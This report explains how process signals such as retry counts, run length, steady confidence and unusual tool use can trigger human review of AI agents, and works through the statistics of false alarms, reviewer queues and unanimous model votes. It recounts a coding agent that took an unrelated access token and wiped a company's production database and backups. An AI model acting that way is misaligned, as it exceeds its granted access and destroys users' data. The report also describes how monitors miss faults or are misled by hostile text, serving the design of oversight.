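# Process signals as triggers for human review of AI agents

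## What process signals are and how they trigger human review

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Companies that use agents usually want a person to step in only at some moments, so they need a rule for choosing them. Some rules depend on what the agent is about to do, and others depend on process signals, which are measurements of how the work is going, for instance how long it has taken, how often a step has failed, or whether several models agree about it. A trigger is a rule, usually a threshold, for when a signal should cause an escalation, which means that the agent's work pauses, stops or joins a queue so that a person can decide or check.

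### Agents, runs and tool calls

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator, acknowledges. The most workable definition is based on tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system equipped with tools that let it act. A tool is an outside function, such as a shell command, a web request or a database query, and each use of one is a tool call. After each call, the model reads the result and picks the next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this whole loop as a run, which continues until it meets an exit condition such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. This report instead uses "run" to mean everything an agent does between one human input and the next, because that boundary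 is more useful for oversight.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median run of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds in the months before February 2026. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A person could read a 45-second run, but the total is harder to review. In a later Anthropic analysis, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool, and many of those people use an agent so that they can do something else meanwhile.

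Human involvement is also less common on more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the model used to classify the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic says one likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. IMDA says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

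### Content and process in one example

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up cloud storage by finding duplicate and abandoned folders and archiving the old ones. During the run, the agent issues a command that would remove a folder of 40,000 files. A checker that reads the command and reports "this command deletes data" has produced a content signal, a judgement of what an action or output does or says. Elsewhere in the same run, the storage service refuses a request and the agent retries it forty times. The retry count is a process signal. It can be recorded without knowing what the request was for, and it would be the same whether the agent was trying to erase payroll records or rename a folder.

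*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes what a coding agent did at PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in April 2026. The agent hit a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it, wiping the production database and its backups. The whole thing took nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, later complained that there was no confirmation step.

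A content trigger on volume deletion would have stopped this if it had checked the command before it ran. A limit on run length would not have helped. A trigger on unusual tool use might have, since taking a credential from an unrelated file is out of pattern for the task. But it would have had to detect that and block the next call within seconds, without also firing the many times a coding agent opens an unexpected file for harmless reasons.

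The line between process and content signals can blur. IMDA lists an agent accessing a system outside the scope of its work under "outlier or atypical behaviour". Which system the agent accessed seems like content, but the fact that it had never accessed that system before is process. A reasonable test is whether one can compute the signal without judging whether the action is right or harmful.

### Four process signals

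Four process signals need to be distinguished: a lack of disagreement between models, uncertainty that barely varies, a long run without human contact, and unusual tool use. The first two are easy to get backwards because each has a much better-known opposite.

The familiar trigger on disagreement works like this. The company asks three models whether each folder is safe to archive, and sends a person the folders on which they split. The familiar trigger on uncertainty has a neat derivation, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out. Let a wrong action cost $c_w$, let a human's time cost $c_\ell$, and let $p$ be the chance that the agent is right. Acting then costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, and asking costs $c_\ell$ whatever happens, so asking is cheaper whenever

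$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as an unnecessary question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. This rule assumes the human's answer is always correct, which is a large assumption when the reviewer is tired. It also requires calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, because the agent can only estimate its chance of being right. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

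Unanimous agreement and unchanging confidence can also trigger human review, though they are less familiar triggers than disagreement and low confidence. Three models that agree on all 3,000 folders may be right about every one, or they may share a mistake, such as treating any folder untouched for two years as abandoned, even one containing tax records that the company must keep for seven. An agent may also report 90% confidence for every folder, easy or hard. A threshold of 75% then escalates nothing, a threshold of 95% escalates everything, and no threshold picks out the doubtful cases.

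The unit changes as well. A split vote points to a particular folder. Unbroken agreement is a property of the whole batch, and it gives the reviewer no hint about which folder to open, so the sensible response is probably to check a sample. (A single confidence figure is arguably closer to content, being the model's verdict on its own answer. How much those figures vary over hundreds of answers is process.)

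A long run can also trigger review, measured by the time, steps or money spent since a person last gave input. OpenAI advises developers to cap an agent's retries or actions and hand over to a human when it exceeds the cap. Claude Code has a similar rule and stops after its actions are repeatedly blocked.

Detecting unusual tool use requires a baseline of normal use. IMDA's examples of unusual use include too many repeated tool calls within a set time, several failed attempts to call a tool, and a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells its customers to record an agent's normal tool usage and reasoning patterns over a representative period and then flag departures from them. It also tells them to roll the baseline forward weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. A new agent has no baseline,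 and bad behaviour that develops slowly enough becomes part of a rolling one.

### What an escalation does

An escalation can queue the run for later review, pause it or end it. IMDA matches the response to the severity of the alert, with scheduled review for low-priority alerts, a temporary halt for higher-priority ones and termination for a catastrophic malfunction.

Pausing the workflow is the most familiar way to bring in a human reviewer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one arrangement in which the workflow issues a token and pauses while an approval application shows the case to a reviewer. The application then returns the token with the reviewer's decision, and the workflow either resumes or refuses the action. Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. AWS suggests a time limit, after which the case goes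 to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

Queueing lets the agent continue without delay while the case waits for a person, but it only suits actions that someone can reverse. In the storage example, a reviewer can check the archived folders on Friday and move a few back, which wouldn't be possible if the agent had deleted them.

Ending a run abandons the remaining work. Ant International, a payments company in an IMDA case study, notifies the user when its agents retry after a failed check and ends the workflow after a set number of failures. The notification matters because ending a run does not by itself alert a human. Camunda's *Detect off-rail agents*, documentation for a product that manages business workflows, recommends that developers catch the error an agent throws when it reaches its limit and route it to a reviewer, so that the process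 does not just fail.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) asks that every flag sent to a reviewer identify who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the available options, a recommended action, why automation cannot decide, what is paused and what event will resume it. Process triggers provide little of this information. A "fortieth retry" flag, for example, gives a reason for stopping and not much else, so someone has to gather the rest from the logs.

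### Counting errors, and alert fatigue

Take 1,000 runs of the storage agent, of which 20 really need a human, and a trigger that escalates any run with more than thirty retries. The counts are invented:

| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not escalated | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that need a human, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of those cases that the trigger escalates, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the trigger escalates, here 49 of 980, or 5%. These 49 escalations are false alarms. Precision is the share of escalated cases that need a human, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. So more than three-quarters of a trigger's escalations can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is only 5%.

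In practice the table is hard to fill in. Reviewers look at the 64 escalated runs, so a company can estimate precision from their verdicts. But nobody looks at the other 936, so the company can't estimate the 5 in the "Not escalated" row, or recall, unless someone audits a sample of those runs.

False alarms take up reviewers' time and can also cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them, or more uninformative ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to structure software around agents, warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. AWS expects humans to rubber-stamp actions if every one is sent to them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI systems weakens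 the skills an overseer needs. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation rather than new measurements of reviewers.

IMDA suggests checking for inadequate review by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Both measures are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves everything in four seconds may be exhausted, trust the system too much, or be supervising an agent that is usually right.

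### The appeal of process signals, and the main doubt

The most obvious advantage of process signals is that they are easy to collect. Logs already hold timestamps, call counts and error codes, and counting retries does not require a second model. The signals are also available early. A reviewer can see that an agent has retried forty times while the run is still going, whereas the company may not learn whether the agent organized its files well until someone later looks for one.

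Process signals are also usable when the reviewer cannot judge the content. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to review it. Such a person cannot tell whether a database change is sound, but can see that it has failed forty times and find someone who can assess it. Medicine has tried a similar approach, with alarms based on nurses' charting. Because a counter does not read text, it also helps when the agent handles untrusted content. AWS warns against having a language model assess risk when it sees the same material as the request it is judging, since hostile text could cause it to mark the request as low-risk.

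People already use cues like these without any formal trigger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The largest group, 32%, came because the user had missing technical context or a correction to supply, which usually takes some understanding of the content. (Claude itself sorted the reasons, so the shares are approximate.)

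The main doubt about process signals is that unusual behavior isn't always a fault. Camunda warns in its instructions that no single indicator proves an agent is stuck, and that an agent calling the same tool many times may be doing a legitimate task. An agent with 3,000 folders to inspect, for example, will make thousands of nearly identical calls. Camunda recommends reading the indicators together, because a stalled state, a rising call count and a growing duration are stronger evidence combined than any one of them. This should reduce false alarms, but it should also lower recall, because a fault that appears in only one indicator will be missed. Some faults appear in none of the indicators, as in the PocketOS run, whose timing was ordinary.

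Partly for this reason, real systems mix process with content. OpenAI pairs its cap on retries with human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions. AWS combines fixed properties of an operation, such as what it does and to which resource, with changing ones such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compresses the idea into one rule:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action is irreversible} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

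Here $\tau$ is a confidence threshold, $B$ is the amount the agent may spend on its own, and $\lor$ means "or". The middle condition is a content signal, and the spending limit is a process signal. The familiar confidence test triggers a request for help when the agent is unsure, but not when its confidence stays high.

Joining conditions with "or" can raise recall but never lower it, and each condition brings its own false alarms. Anthropic judged 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls to be irreversible. At that rate, the content condition, which checks for irreversible actions, would by itself stop an agent making 200 calls in a run between one and two times on average. A mixed rule also makes it hard to tell which signals are useful. If the rule catches a bad run, the check for irreversible actions may have been solely responsible, and the spending limit may have added only interruptions.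 A company can find out only if it logs which condition fired each time and what the reviewer decided.

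## Theory: how many false alarms a trigger produces

A trigger with fairly low error rates can still send reviewers almost only false alarms, because the cases that need a human are usually rare. The share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate, and a company can calculate it before building anything.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of those actions need human review. The company's trigger has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so it escalates 9 of the 10, along with about 500 of the other 9,990. Precision is therefore 9 in 509, or under 2%. If each review takes five minutes, reviewers spend about 42 hours a day to find those nine actions.

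The general formula is Bayes' rule. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Odds show why lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision more than raising recall. Before any alarm, the odds that an action needs a human are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by $r/f$, here 0.90/0.05 = 18, which makes them 18 to 999. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only to 20, and precision would still be under 2%. Lowering the false-positive rate can raise the multiplier without limit, but the rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for true and false alarms to be equal in number.

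This is an old argument in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, so Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, are the limiting factor. Published detectors that flagged unusual behavior had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. Those detectors date from the 1990s, but a trigger on unusual tool use works on the same principle. Base rates are also still low. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*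 (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one security team that linked only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to real attacks.

A test set can hide all this if half its cases are bad. Here is the same trigger, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, at different base rates:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 8% | 61% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Some recent evaluations of AI monitors correct for this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee unethical actions, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. No model it tested reached 70% precision while catching at least three quarters of the bad cases. The 8% is a stand-in based on the share of user queries that are malicious, and precision would be lower if agents misbehave less often than users do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*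 (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives figures for whole agent runs, using a detector with 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Its precision is 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if one in a hundred does.

The results also depend heavily on whether a case is a single action or a whole run. Suppose the 10,000 actions come in 200 runs of 50, with the 10 problems in 10 different runs. A trigger that caught 90% of bad runs and flagged 5% of harmless ones would escalate 9 bad runs and about 10 harmless ones, for a precision near 49%. But a 5% false alarm rate is much harder to achieve per run than per action. If false alarms were independent, a trigger that misfired on 5% of harmless actions would misfire at least once in 92% of harmless runs. Keeping the rate per run at 5% would require a rate per action of about 0.1%. A 50-action run also takes longer than five minutes to review.

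The absence of a flag is also less informative than it seems. About 99.99% of unflagged actions are fine, but so are 99.9% of all actions.

### When false alarms are worth their price

Low precision alone is not a reason to switch a trigger off. Reading 500 harmless cases to find nine bad ones is worthwhile if mistakes are serious enough. Under the cost rule introduced earlier, a case should be escalated when the chance $p$ of being right is below $1-c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of a review and $c_w$ is the cost of a mistake.

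This is the "reject option" from pattern recognition, where a machine may decline to classify an input that it would probably get wrong. The standard reference, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also shows how to compute the error rate from how the reject rate changes with the threshold. No one has to label the cases, because the extra ones that a slightly stricter threshold rejects have a chance of error about equal to the threshold. This only works if the probabilities are correct, which is a demanding requirement for a language model's stated confidence.

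A retry counter or a timer doesn't produce a $p$, but its precision, the average chance of trouble among the cases it escalates, can take the place of $1-p$. In the example, if a five-minute review costs \$5, a day's reviews cost about \$2,540 and find nine problems, or \$283 each. The company loses money on these reviews if a typical mistake costs \$100, but if a mistake costs \$1,000, it avoids \$9,000 of damage for about \$2,540. If tired reviewers catch only half of the bad cases they see, a mistake has to cost twice as much, \$565, for the reviews to break even.

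A trigger can be worthwhile on average even when the cases just above its threshold are not worth reviewing. For example, runs with ninety retries may be far riskier than runs with thirty-one. The threshold should be set so that the cases just above it are barely worth a review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when a trigger uses the agent's own estimate of $p$, expected cost grows with the size of any systematic error in the estimate, in either direction. Say a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, so the threshold is 99%. An agent that overstates its chances by three points will keep acting until its true chance falls below 96%, where acting costs four times as much as asking. When problems are rare, all of the useful thresholds lie in this range, and a model whose confidence comes in steps of five points can't tell the cases apart. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving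 Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. An agent might similarly use one threshold for deletions and another for emails. Benchmark tests of whether language models follow the cost rule at all are covered later.

### Ranking cases under a fixed budget

Under the cost rule, every review costs the same and the company can always buy one more. Most companies instead have a fixed team of reviewers. One reviewer working eight hours at five minutes a case can handle 96 cases a day, but the trigger sends 509.

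Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the constraint as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of cases, $L$ is the time each one needs, and $C$ is the hours available. When the constraint isn't met, either some cases get no review or all of them get a less thorough one. If the reviewer in the example picks 96 alarms at random, they will include, on average, fewer than two of the ten real problems, so recall falls from 90% for the trigger alone to 17% after review. If the reviewer opens every alarm, each gets 57 seconds. Naito cites evidence from patent offices on the effect of shorter reviews. When promotion cuts the hours an examiner has per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and the patents granted are less often valid.

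The better response is to rank the cases by risk and review from the top until time runs out. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy is a cut-off on ranked risk, whether one fixes the penalty for each review, the tolerable error rate or the share of cases the machine must handle itself. Only the position of the cut-off changes. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had apparently worked out both the fixed-penalty and the fixed-budget versions by 1957.

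In that proof, only the order of the cases matters. If an agent is overconfident on every case but still less confident on the harder ones, its confidence is useless with a threshold of 99% but works well for choosing the riskiest 96 cases. When several cases share the risk level at the cut-off, the optimal policy picks among them at random. Counters produce many ties, and a yes-or-no alarm is the extreme case, with 509 cases tied, which is why the reviewer above did so badly. A company short of reviewers should therefore keep the retry count itself, not only a record of whether it passed thirty. Naagarajan and Streif give similar advice for their failure detector, suggesting that the score be used to rank runs and the threshold be set by the number of alerts people can manage.

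Some reviews take longer than others, so a team with a fixed number of hours covers the most risk by ranking cases by risk *per minute of review*. This counts against run length, one of the four process signals, because the longest runs may well be the riskiest but are also the slowest to check. Naito proposes estimating review effort from countable features, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application, without judging the content. The equivalent for an agent run would be the number of steps and files touched. Naito says that nobody has validated the score.

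Adding reviewers may help for only a few years if the review load keeps growing. In Naito's model, if the load grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. But the model describes institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and journals. A company can slow the growth because it decides how many agents it runs.

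### Dispatching reviewers within a case

All of this assumes that a person reviews either all of a case or none of it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a case a human should review. They test this on peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, splitting the judgment of a paper into ten aspects, such as novelty, clarity and the rigor of the evidence. A language model scores all ten, a human judges only a few, and a statistical model combines the two to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

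Under a linear model, the value of asking a human about aspect $j$ comes down to a product:

$$\text{value}_j = \beta_j^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp}).$$

Here $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human's judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly that part is related to the outcome. A human is worth asking when this part is large and matters to the outcome. If an AI always scores papers half a point too high but ranks them as people do, asking a human adds little, because a correction can remove the bias. Asking can add much more when the AI's scores barely vary, since they then leave much of the human's judgment unexplained.

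On 3,408 papers, this rule came close to full human review with humans judging three of the ten aspects. With GPT-5-mini, the average error was 0.475 points, compared with 0.481 when humans judged all ten aspects and about 0.70 for the AI's scores alone. Simpler rules did worse than this one. Choosing the aspects where human and AI were predicted to disagree most added 0.08 to 0.14 points of error when humans judged two aspects. Ranking aspects by importance alone was often worse than choosing at random.

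There are reasons to discount the numbers. No reviewers took part. A language model extracted the "human" judgments from old reviews, and those same reviews supplied the scores to predict. When Tan and colleagues took the judgments from one reviewer and the target scores from the others, two aspects still recovered 86% to 94% of the gap between the AI alone and the full set of signals, so the overlap doesn't fully explain the finding. The method is also less adaptive than it sounds. With a budget of three, the rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have done as well.

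The most relevant result for rare problems is that the rule never chose ethics. Fewer than 4% of the reviews mention ethics, so that signal has almost no variance to explain. An agent's serious mistakes are even rarer. Tan and colleagues recommend that the institution always have humans review such aspects, whatever the rule chooses, and fully review a random sample of cases. For a company with agents, this would mean, for example, always having a person check what the agent deleted, regardless of how the rest of the run scored.

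### What queues add

A daily budget says nothing about when the reviews happen, and an agent that has paused is waiting. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, uses a standard queueing formula for the wait. With one reviewer it reduces to

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \text{time per review},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that escalations fill. At five minutes a review, a reviewer who is busy half the time keeps each case waiting five minutes. At 80% the wait is 20 minutes, at 90% it is 45, and at 95% it is over an hour and a half. At 100% the queue grows without limit. So the 96-case day from the earlier example is fine for reviewing finished work overnight and hopeless for paused agents.

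In Besanson's example, purchase orders over €50,000 wait up to ten minutes for a decision, and the system refuses any order still undecided by then. Keeping even the *average* wait to ten minutes would require the single reviewer to be idle a third of the time. The formula also assumes that escalations arrive independently. Process triggers are likely to violate that assumption and make waits longer than the formula predicts, since a single outage at a storage provider would make every agent retry at once.

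Like AWS, Besanson wants refusal to be the default, because approval by default would remove oversight when the load is highest. But with refusal as the default, false alarms block legitimate work.

Another option is to vary the threshold with the backlog. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat escalation as a control problem and add a term to the cost rule: a case should go to a human only if the expected cost of acting exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying everyone behind it. That delay grows with the backlog, so the optimal threshold rises as the queue lengthens, and the agent decides some cases that a person would have reviewed at a quieter time. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), spending longer on each check also raises the threshold for checking anything. Raising the threshold in this way is efficient, but it's an uncomfortable property in a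 safety measure. Wang and Rachev also prove that the approach has a limit. If the cases that a company considers too risky to automate exceed what its reviewers can handle, no threshold will work, and the company has to hire people or run fewer agents. Their model assumes that reviewers stay perfectly accurate however long the queue gets, so the real limit is probably lower.

### Joining triggers with "or" and "and"

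Suppose the company adds a second trigger, also with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose too that the triggers are independent, meaning that among harmless actions one trigger's alarms are no guide to the other's, and likewise among actions that need a human. Then:

| Rule | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 90% | 500 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
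| Either fires ("or") | 99% | 974 | 1.0% | 82 hours |
| Both fire ("and") | 81% | 25 | 24% | 2.8 hours |

Combining the triggers with "or" finds one more problem a day but produces about 475 more false alarms. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), independent triggers with false-positive rates $f_i$ have a joint rate of $1-\prod_i(1-f_i)$, and whether or not the triggers are independent, the joint rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. Four process triggers at 5% each would escalate about 18.5% of harmless actions if independent, and at most 20% otherwise. Limiting each trigger to 1.25% would guarantee a total of at most 5%, but each would then miss more problems.

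*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows the size of that penalty by pairing monitors that read the content of requests. Two monitors, each set to a 1% false-positive rate, together flagged 1.8% of harmless requests and missed 108 of 344 harmful ones. Stricter thresholds brought their combined false-positive rate back to 1%, but the pair then missed 163 harmful requests.

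Requiring both triggers to fire ("and") does well in the table because the triggers are independent. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 18, so two of them turn 1 to 999 into 324 to 999. The loss of recall is small only because both triggers have high recall. Requiring four independent triggers to fire would catch 66% of the bad cases if each had 90% recall, and 6% if each had 50%.

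Process signals are unlikely to be independent, however. Forty retries make a run longer, so a retry trigger and a length trigger will often misfire on the same harmless run. If the correlation between the two triggers' false alarms is a modest 0.3, the "and" rule produces about 167 false alarms a day instead of 25, and precision drops from 24% to under 5%. The pairing that works best also depends on the rule. "Or" gains most when the triggers miss different cases, and "and" gains most when they misfire on different cases, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) observes. (Its own demonstration of "and" is weak evidence, since one of its two monitors had no false alarms to begin with.)

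Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, measured how correlated errors affect accuracy as the number of detectors grows. They gave each camera in a simulated room its own vision model and asked whether a given object was present. Under a rule that counted the object as present if any camera's model answered yes, accuracy on absent objects fell from 79.9% with 4 cameras to 46.6% with 32. It would have fallen to about 17% if the errors had been independent, so correlation slowed the decline. Requiring agreement between cameras missed objects that only one camera could see. Asking the model to check the views that had produced a yes removed only some of the false alarms.

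Combining the scores before applying any threshold did work. Each model sent its probability of "yes", and the team compared the combined score with a cut-off fitted to the number of cameras. With 32 cameras this reached 96.6% balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on present and absent objects), against 73.3% for "any yes" and 92.2% for the best rule that used only yes-or-no answers. One very confident camera could still be enough for a "yes", but a handful of weakly confident ones were not. The same approach should suit process signals, since retry counts and run lengths are already scores. But fitting the cut-off requires labelled examples, or a stronger model's answers in their place, and a company with ten real problems a day will be slow to collect examples of them.

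The company can check for correlated false alarms much sooner. Nearly all of its traffic is harmless, so unlabelled logs are enough for this check. Two independent triggers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should fire together on roughly 30 of the 10,000 actions, counting the real problems. If they fire together on 170, the second trigger adds little. To find out whether the triggers also miss the same problems, people have to review actions that neither trigger escalated.

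## Theory: when agreement or steady confidence is itself a warning

Models that agree may share a mistake, as in the storage example. Five models are very unlikely to all go wrong separately, but they may be much more likely to share one wrong idea, and the vote is 5–0 in both cases.

### Too many witnesses

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that extra witnesses who agree can make a conclusion less likely to be true. Its main example is an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of six people. The error rates come from an earlier experiment, in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time and 80% of them picked somebody when the culprit was absent. An innocent suspect would therefore have about a 13.3% chance of being picked.

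Now suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ witnesses have all picked the suspect,

$$P(\text{guilty}) = \frac{0.99 \cdot 0.52^n + 0.01 \cdot 0.9^n}{0.99\,(0.52^n + 0.133^n) + 0.02 \cdot 0.9^n}.$$

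The probability of guilt is 79% when one witness identifies the suspect and 94% when three do. It then falls to 88% with five witnesses, 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen. It never reaches 95%. At a fair parade, thirteen witnesses would all recognize a guilty suspect only about once in 4,900 tries, whereas at a biased parade they would all pick the suspect a quarter of the time. Bias is therefore a much better explanation for thirteen matching identifications, and identifications at a biased parade are no evidence of guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three.

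The effect depends on witnesses at a fair identity parade often failing to recognize a guilty suspect. If they recognized the suspect 95% of the time, more often than witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect, each further witness who picked the suspect would strengthen the case. Language models are often that accurate, and in those cases we should expect them to agree unanimously.

Gunn and colleagues argue that if a rule accepts a conclusion once enough sources agree, it may also need an upper limit, beyond which the agreement itself suggests that something has gone wrong.

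### The court that could not convict unanimously

Gunn and colleagues find an old precedent in the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law. In the version on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, Rav Kahana says that if every judge of a Sanhedrin, or high court, votes to convict in a capital case, the court acquits the defendant. Gunn and colleagues model a court of 23 judges who vote to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but vote to convict 95% of the time if the proceedings are biased. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt in their model is about 59% after a unanimous vote to convict, 79% with one dissenter and 95% with two. They admit that the exact probabilities are unlikely to be right, since judges talk to one another.

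The Talmud gives a procedural reason for the rule. A court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thought of a defense, and if all the judges already favored conviction, nobody would be looking for one. *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes how later commentators disagreed about the rule. In the nineteenth century, Zvi Hirsh Chajes thought that a court without a single dissenter should be suspected of collusion, which is close to the statistical argument. In the Middle Ages, Meir Halevi Abulafia read the key verb as "sent away", so that a unanimously convicted defendant went straight to execution. Others argued over whether the rule covered courts of 23 or only the Great Sanhedrin of 71. The rule is a good illustration of the idea, but it isn't evidence that anyone tested the idea and found that it worked.

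Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* formally models the suspicion of collusion. In the model, there is a small probability that an outside power has captured the court, which then convicts unanimously whatever the facts. If five judges are each right 90% of the time, a 4–1 vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 729. A 5–0 vote would multiply them by 59,049 if the court were certainly free, but a 1% chance of capture cuts that to about 59. If the chance of capture is above about 1 in 1,250, a 5–0 vote is weaker evidence of guilt than a 4–1 vote, because a captured court would not have produced a dissenter.

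Dewan's argument fails if the outside power packs only a majority of the seats, because dissent then continues and the vote looks ordinary. The equivalent for a panel of models is a flaw that three of the five share. This should worry a company less, because it tends to produce 3–2 votes, which the usual disagreement trigger already sends to human review. Dewan is also suspicious of unanimous convictions but not unanimous acquittals. A company could likewise check unanimous votes to delete a folder but not unanimous votes to keep it.

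### A panel of five models

Suppose five models each answer a yes/no question, such as whether a folder is safe to archive, and each errs 10% of the time, independently. In a further 2% of cases a shared flaw makes all five wrong. It might be the assumption from the storage example that any folder untouched for two years is abandoned. In 10,000 cases, the votes would on average come out like this:

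| Vote | Cases | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5,987 | 200 | 3.3% |
| 4–1 | 3,219 | 4 | 0.14% |
| 3–2 | 794 | 79 | 10% |

A trigger that escalates only split votes sends about 40% of the cases to humans and catches about 30% of the majority's errors. The other 70% of those errors occur in unanimous votes. Without the shared flaw, about 0.002% of unanimous votes would be wrong. The flaw affects one case in fifty and makes that rate nearly 2,000 times higher. As in Dewan's court, a single dissenter is reassuring. The 4–1 votes are by far the least likely to be wrong, yet they take up most of the reviewers' time.

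Adding models cannot bring the majority's error rate below 2%, because they all share the flaw. As the panel grows, unanimous votes become rarer on cases the flaw doesn't affect, so flawed cases make up a larger share of the unanimous votes. With ten models, 5.5% of unanimous votes would be wrong, and with twenty, 14%.

The 2% figure is invented, but it doesn't require unusually similar models. It gives any two models' errors a correlation of about 0.15. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a higher average, 0.21, among ten language models acting as judges.

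Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the case for trusting agreement. Independently trained models tend to make different mistakes, so their wrong answers scatter while the right answer collects votes. What remains is a "shared-error floor", the share of all questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. If the models have average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, and a model that errs lands on the popular wrong answer with probability $s$, the floor for $M$ models is

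$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Liu measured floors of zero on AIME competition mathematics, 3.0% on graduate science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question. The formula was off by 0.9 percentage points on average, which is acceptable for a floor of 14% but too large to reliably distinguish 0.4% from 1.4%.

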